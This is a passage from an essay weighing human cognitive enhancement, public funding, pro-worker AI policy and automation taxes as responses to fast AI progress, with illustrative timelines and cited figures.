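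*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the opposing case. Smarter people would probably contribute most to AI research that depends on new ideas and needs little hardware, which is also the hardest to regulate. Large AI companies would attract others by offering money and status. Regulation would speed up less than AI research, because persuading the public and negotiating rules depend more on time and legwork than on brilliance. Alignment research is also harder to divide among many people than research that makes AI more capable.

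The essay also answers the reversal test. Today's institutions have adapted to current levels of human intelligence, so regulators might not keep up with a sudden rise, even if the current level is not ideal in itself. If one country enhanced its people and refused to share the method, rival governments might also rush to build AGI.

A reader also objected that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Intelligence may have little effect on which problems people choose to work on.

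Enhancing researchers' cognitive ability is much easier to defend alongside a halt to work on superintelligence than as a substitute for one. To use invented figures, if dangerous superintelligence is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away, enhanced researchers who double the speed of both bring superintelligence in 5 years and the solution in 15. Superintelligence still comes first, and people have less time. If a halt has already stopped work on superintelligence, the same researchers find the solution in 15 years instead of 30, and superintelligence does not arrive before it.

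The science behind an enhancement can also help AI developers, though some methods are riskier than others. Embryo selection copies gene combinations already found in able people, without anyone having to understand how those genes produce thought. Implants that improve reasoning, and especially brain emulations, would require discoveries about how the brain works. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on If Anyone Builds It that AI researchers might use those discoveries first.

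Yudkowsky and Soares also take seriously the worry that enhanced people might seize power. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution. That plan might work for adults, but nobody can check an embryo's character. Benson-Tilsen assumes that any method would be open to everyone, because restricting it to people of good character seems largely unworkable and ethically fraught. With open access, some enhanced people would probably work for AI companies.

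### Public money for enhancement

Philanthropy now pays for some of this research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund chose human self-enhancement as one of its themes for 2026, and *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026) puts the planned grants at $2 million to $4 million. By comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend $4 million on capital investment about every three minutes.

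A government could spend far more. The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion and took 13 years. The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion, or some $260 billion in 2020 prices, little more than a third of what the four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. But the people working on both programmes could measure their progress. Geneticists could track how much DNA they had read, and engineers could test a rocket and redesign it within months. Researchers trying to produce exceptional scientists would wait decades for the final result.

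Public money would speed up cognitive enhancement, but not nearly enough to match AI. Suppose a programme made every researcher ten times as productive over 23 years, far more than existing methods offer. Total human research effort would then grow by about 15 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year.

Benson-Tilsen makes a more modest case for funding in *New cause area*, where the aim is to have powerful enhancement in 40 years instead of 50. Even if AGI will more likely than not arrive within 15 years, it might take much longer, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that gaining those ten years would reduce the risk of human extinction by roughly one percentage point. The funding is then insurance in case AI stalls or governments halt it. Benson-Tilsen also writes in the *Overview of strong human intelligence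 amplification methods* that delaying AGI "only helps if you have an out". If that is right, a halt would in turn need enhancement to be useful.

The main objection comes from the history of eugenics. One commenter on *New cause area* points out that the people who develop a technology do not decide how governments use it, and that atrocities have often followed when one group regarded another as genetically inferior. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents should make the choices, that the methods should be cheap and open to everyone, and that hopes of benefiting humanity must never justify pressuring parents. A public programme would make that last condition harder to keep, because a state that paid for cleverer children in order to compete with rivals would have a motive to pressure parents.

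There are less contentious ways to spend the money. Another commenter claims that a charity working to eliminate lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this should be a priority if the figure is right, but notes that once the lead is gone, this approach can't raise IQ any further.

### Steering AI towards extending workers

Governments could also try to keep people useful by changing which AI tools companies build. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define a technology as pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the three tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, while another suggests tests to a trained mechanic and generates realistic cases for practice. Either may get the aircraft repaired,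 but mechanics benefit from learning more only if they use the second.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose using the government's buying power. American government programmes pay for 43 per cent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. This approach has worked before. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues also want research grants for tools that work well with people. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which is less than the four technology companies' capital spending over two days.

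These policies would raise assisted ability, but people would keep pace only if they improved on what AI achieves alone. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a machine must be nearly flawless to replace an expert but need only be helpful to assist one. The advantage of assisting over replacing shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. In the diagnosis trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who used it, so a hospital that required doctors to work with GPT-4 would have made more mistakes than one that used GPT-4 alone, unless it also changed how doctors used the system.

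The economist Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker technology in advance. Experts are paid well partly because their skills are scarce, so a tool that helps more people teach well could reduce the pay of today's best teachers. Mass literacy reduced the pay of the few who could once read. Gans is right that spreading a skill can lower its price, but spreading it also increases what people can do. A policy meant to improve human ability should therefore welcome some tools that fail the pro-worker test.

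Gans also objects that the proposed policies do not follow from a clear market failure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do identify one, and in their model only a tax on each automated task fully corrects it. Retraining, a universal basic income and taxes on capital income all fall short. With ten firms and the figures used above, the tax would be $18,900 a year for each automated job, equal to the sales the other firms lose. It would cut automation by nearly half.

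Even a tax this large would barely change AI's growth rate. If it halved the effective compute available to AI companies, they would make up the loss in about 3.6 months at tenfold annual growth. The tax would have to keep rising to hold growth down. Even if it stopped spending from growing, effective compute could still grow as much as 4.5-fold a year.

Economists also disagree about when to tax AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that a government should subsidise AI at first, because AI narrows the pay gap between cognitive and manual workers. The government should switch to a tax once AI has cut cognitive workers' pay so far that they consider moving to manual jobs.

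Governments may change their taxes simply because they need the money. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, point out that most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario for the European Union, automation makes the economy 12 per cent larger, yet deficits rise by nearly 1 per cent of the economy's value added if public services keep up with demand. Countries may start by withdrawing subsidies. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first "robot tax", in South Korea, was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation, and research suggests the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. But a country that taxes AI when others don't risks driving investment abroad, so rivalry limits taxes as well as pauses.

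### Using AI to speed up enhancement

AI might help scientists solve the remaining problems in enhancement much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems built specifically for biotechnology could contribute. How much time this would save depends on how much of the delay comes from laboratory work. The durations below are assumptions:

| Method | Laboratory work | Unavoidable wait | Total now | Total with laboratory work ten times faster |
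|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing adults' genes | 4 years | 6 years of trials | 10 years | 6.4 years |
| Repeated selection in cell culture | 10 years | 23 years for pregnancy, childhood and education | 33 years | 24 years |

Making laboratory work ten times faster would shorten the total time by only about a third for adults and a quarter for children. Even at the original, slower rate, AI time horizons would double 11 times in 6.4 years.

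Governments could shorten some of the waiting. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, partly because governments paid for factories before trial results were in and let stages of testing overlap. But those trials needed only months to show who caught the virus, while a trial of enhanced children would take many years to show whether they were cleverer and still healthy, and longer to show whether they became better researchers.

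The same AI systems would meanwhile be speeding up AI research, where an experiment may take hours or weeks and researchers don't have to wait for a child to grow up. To favour people, a government would have to allow AI in biology while restricting its use in AI research. That policy would be close to the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. One commenter on *New cause area* suggests instead building a safe superintelligence first and having it develop human enhancement. People might then become far more capable than they are today, but AI would already have overtaken them.
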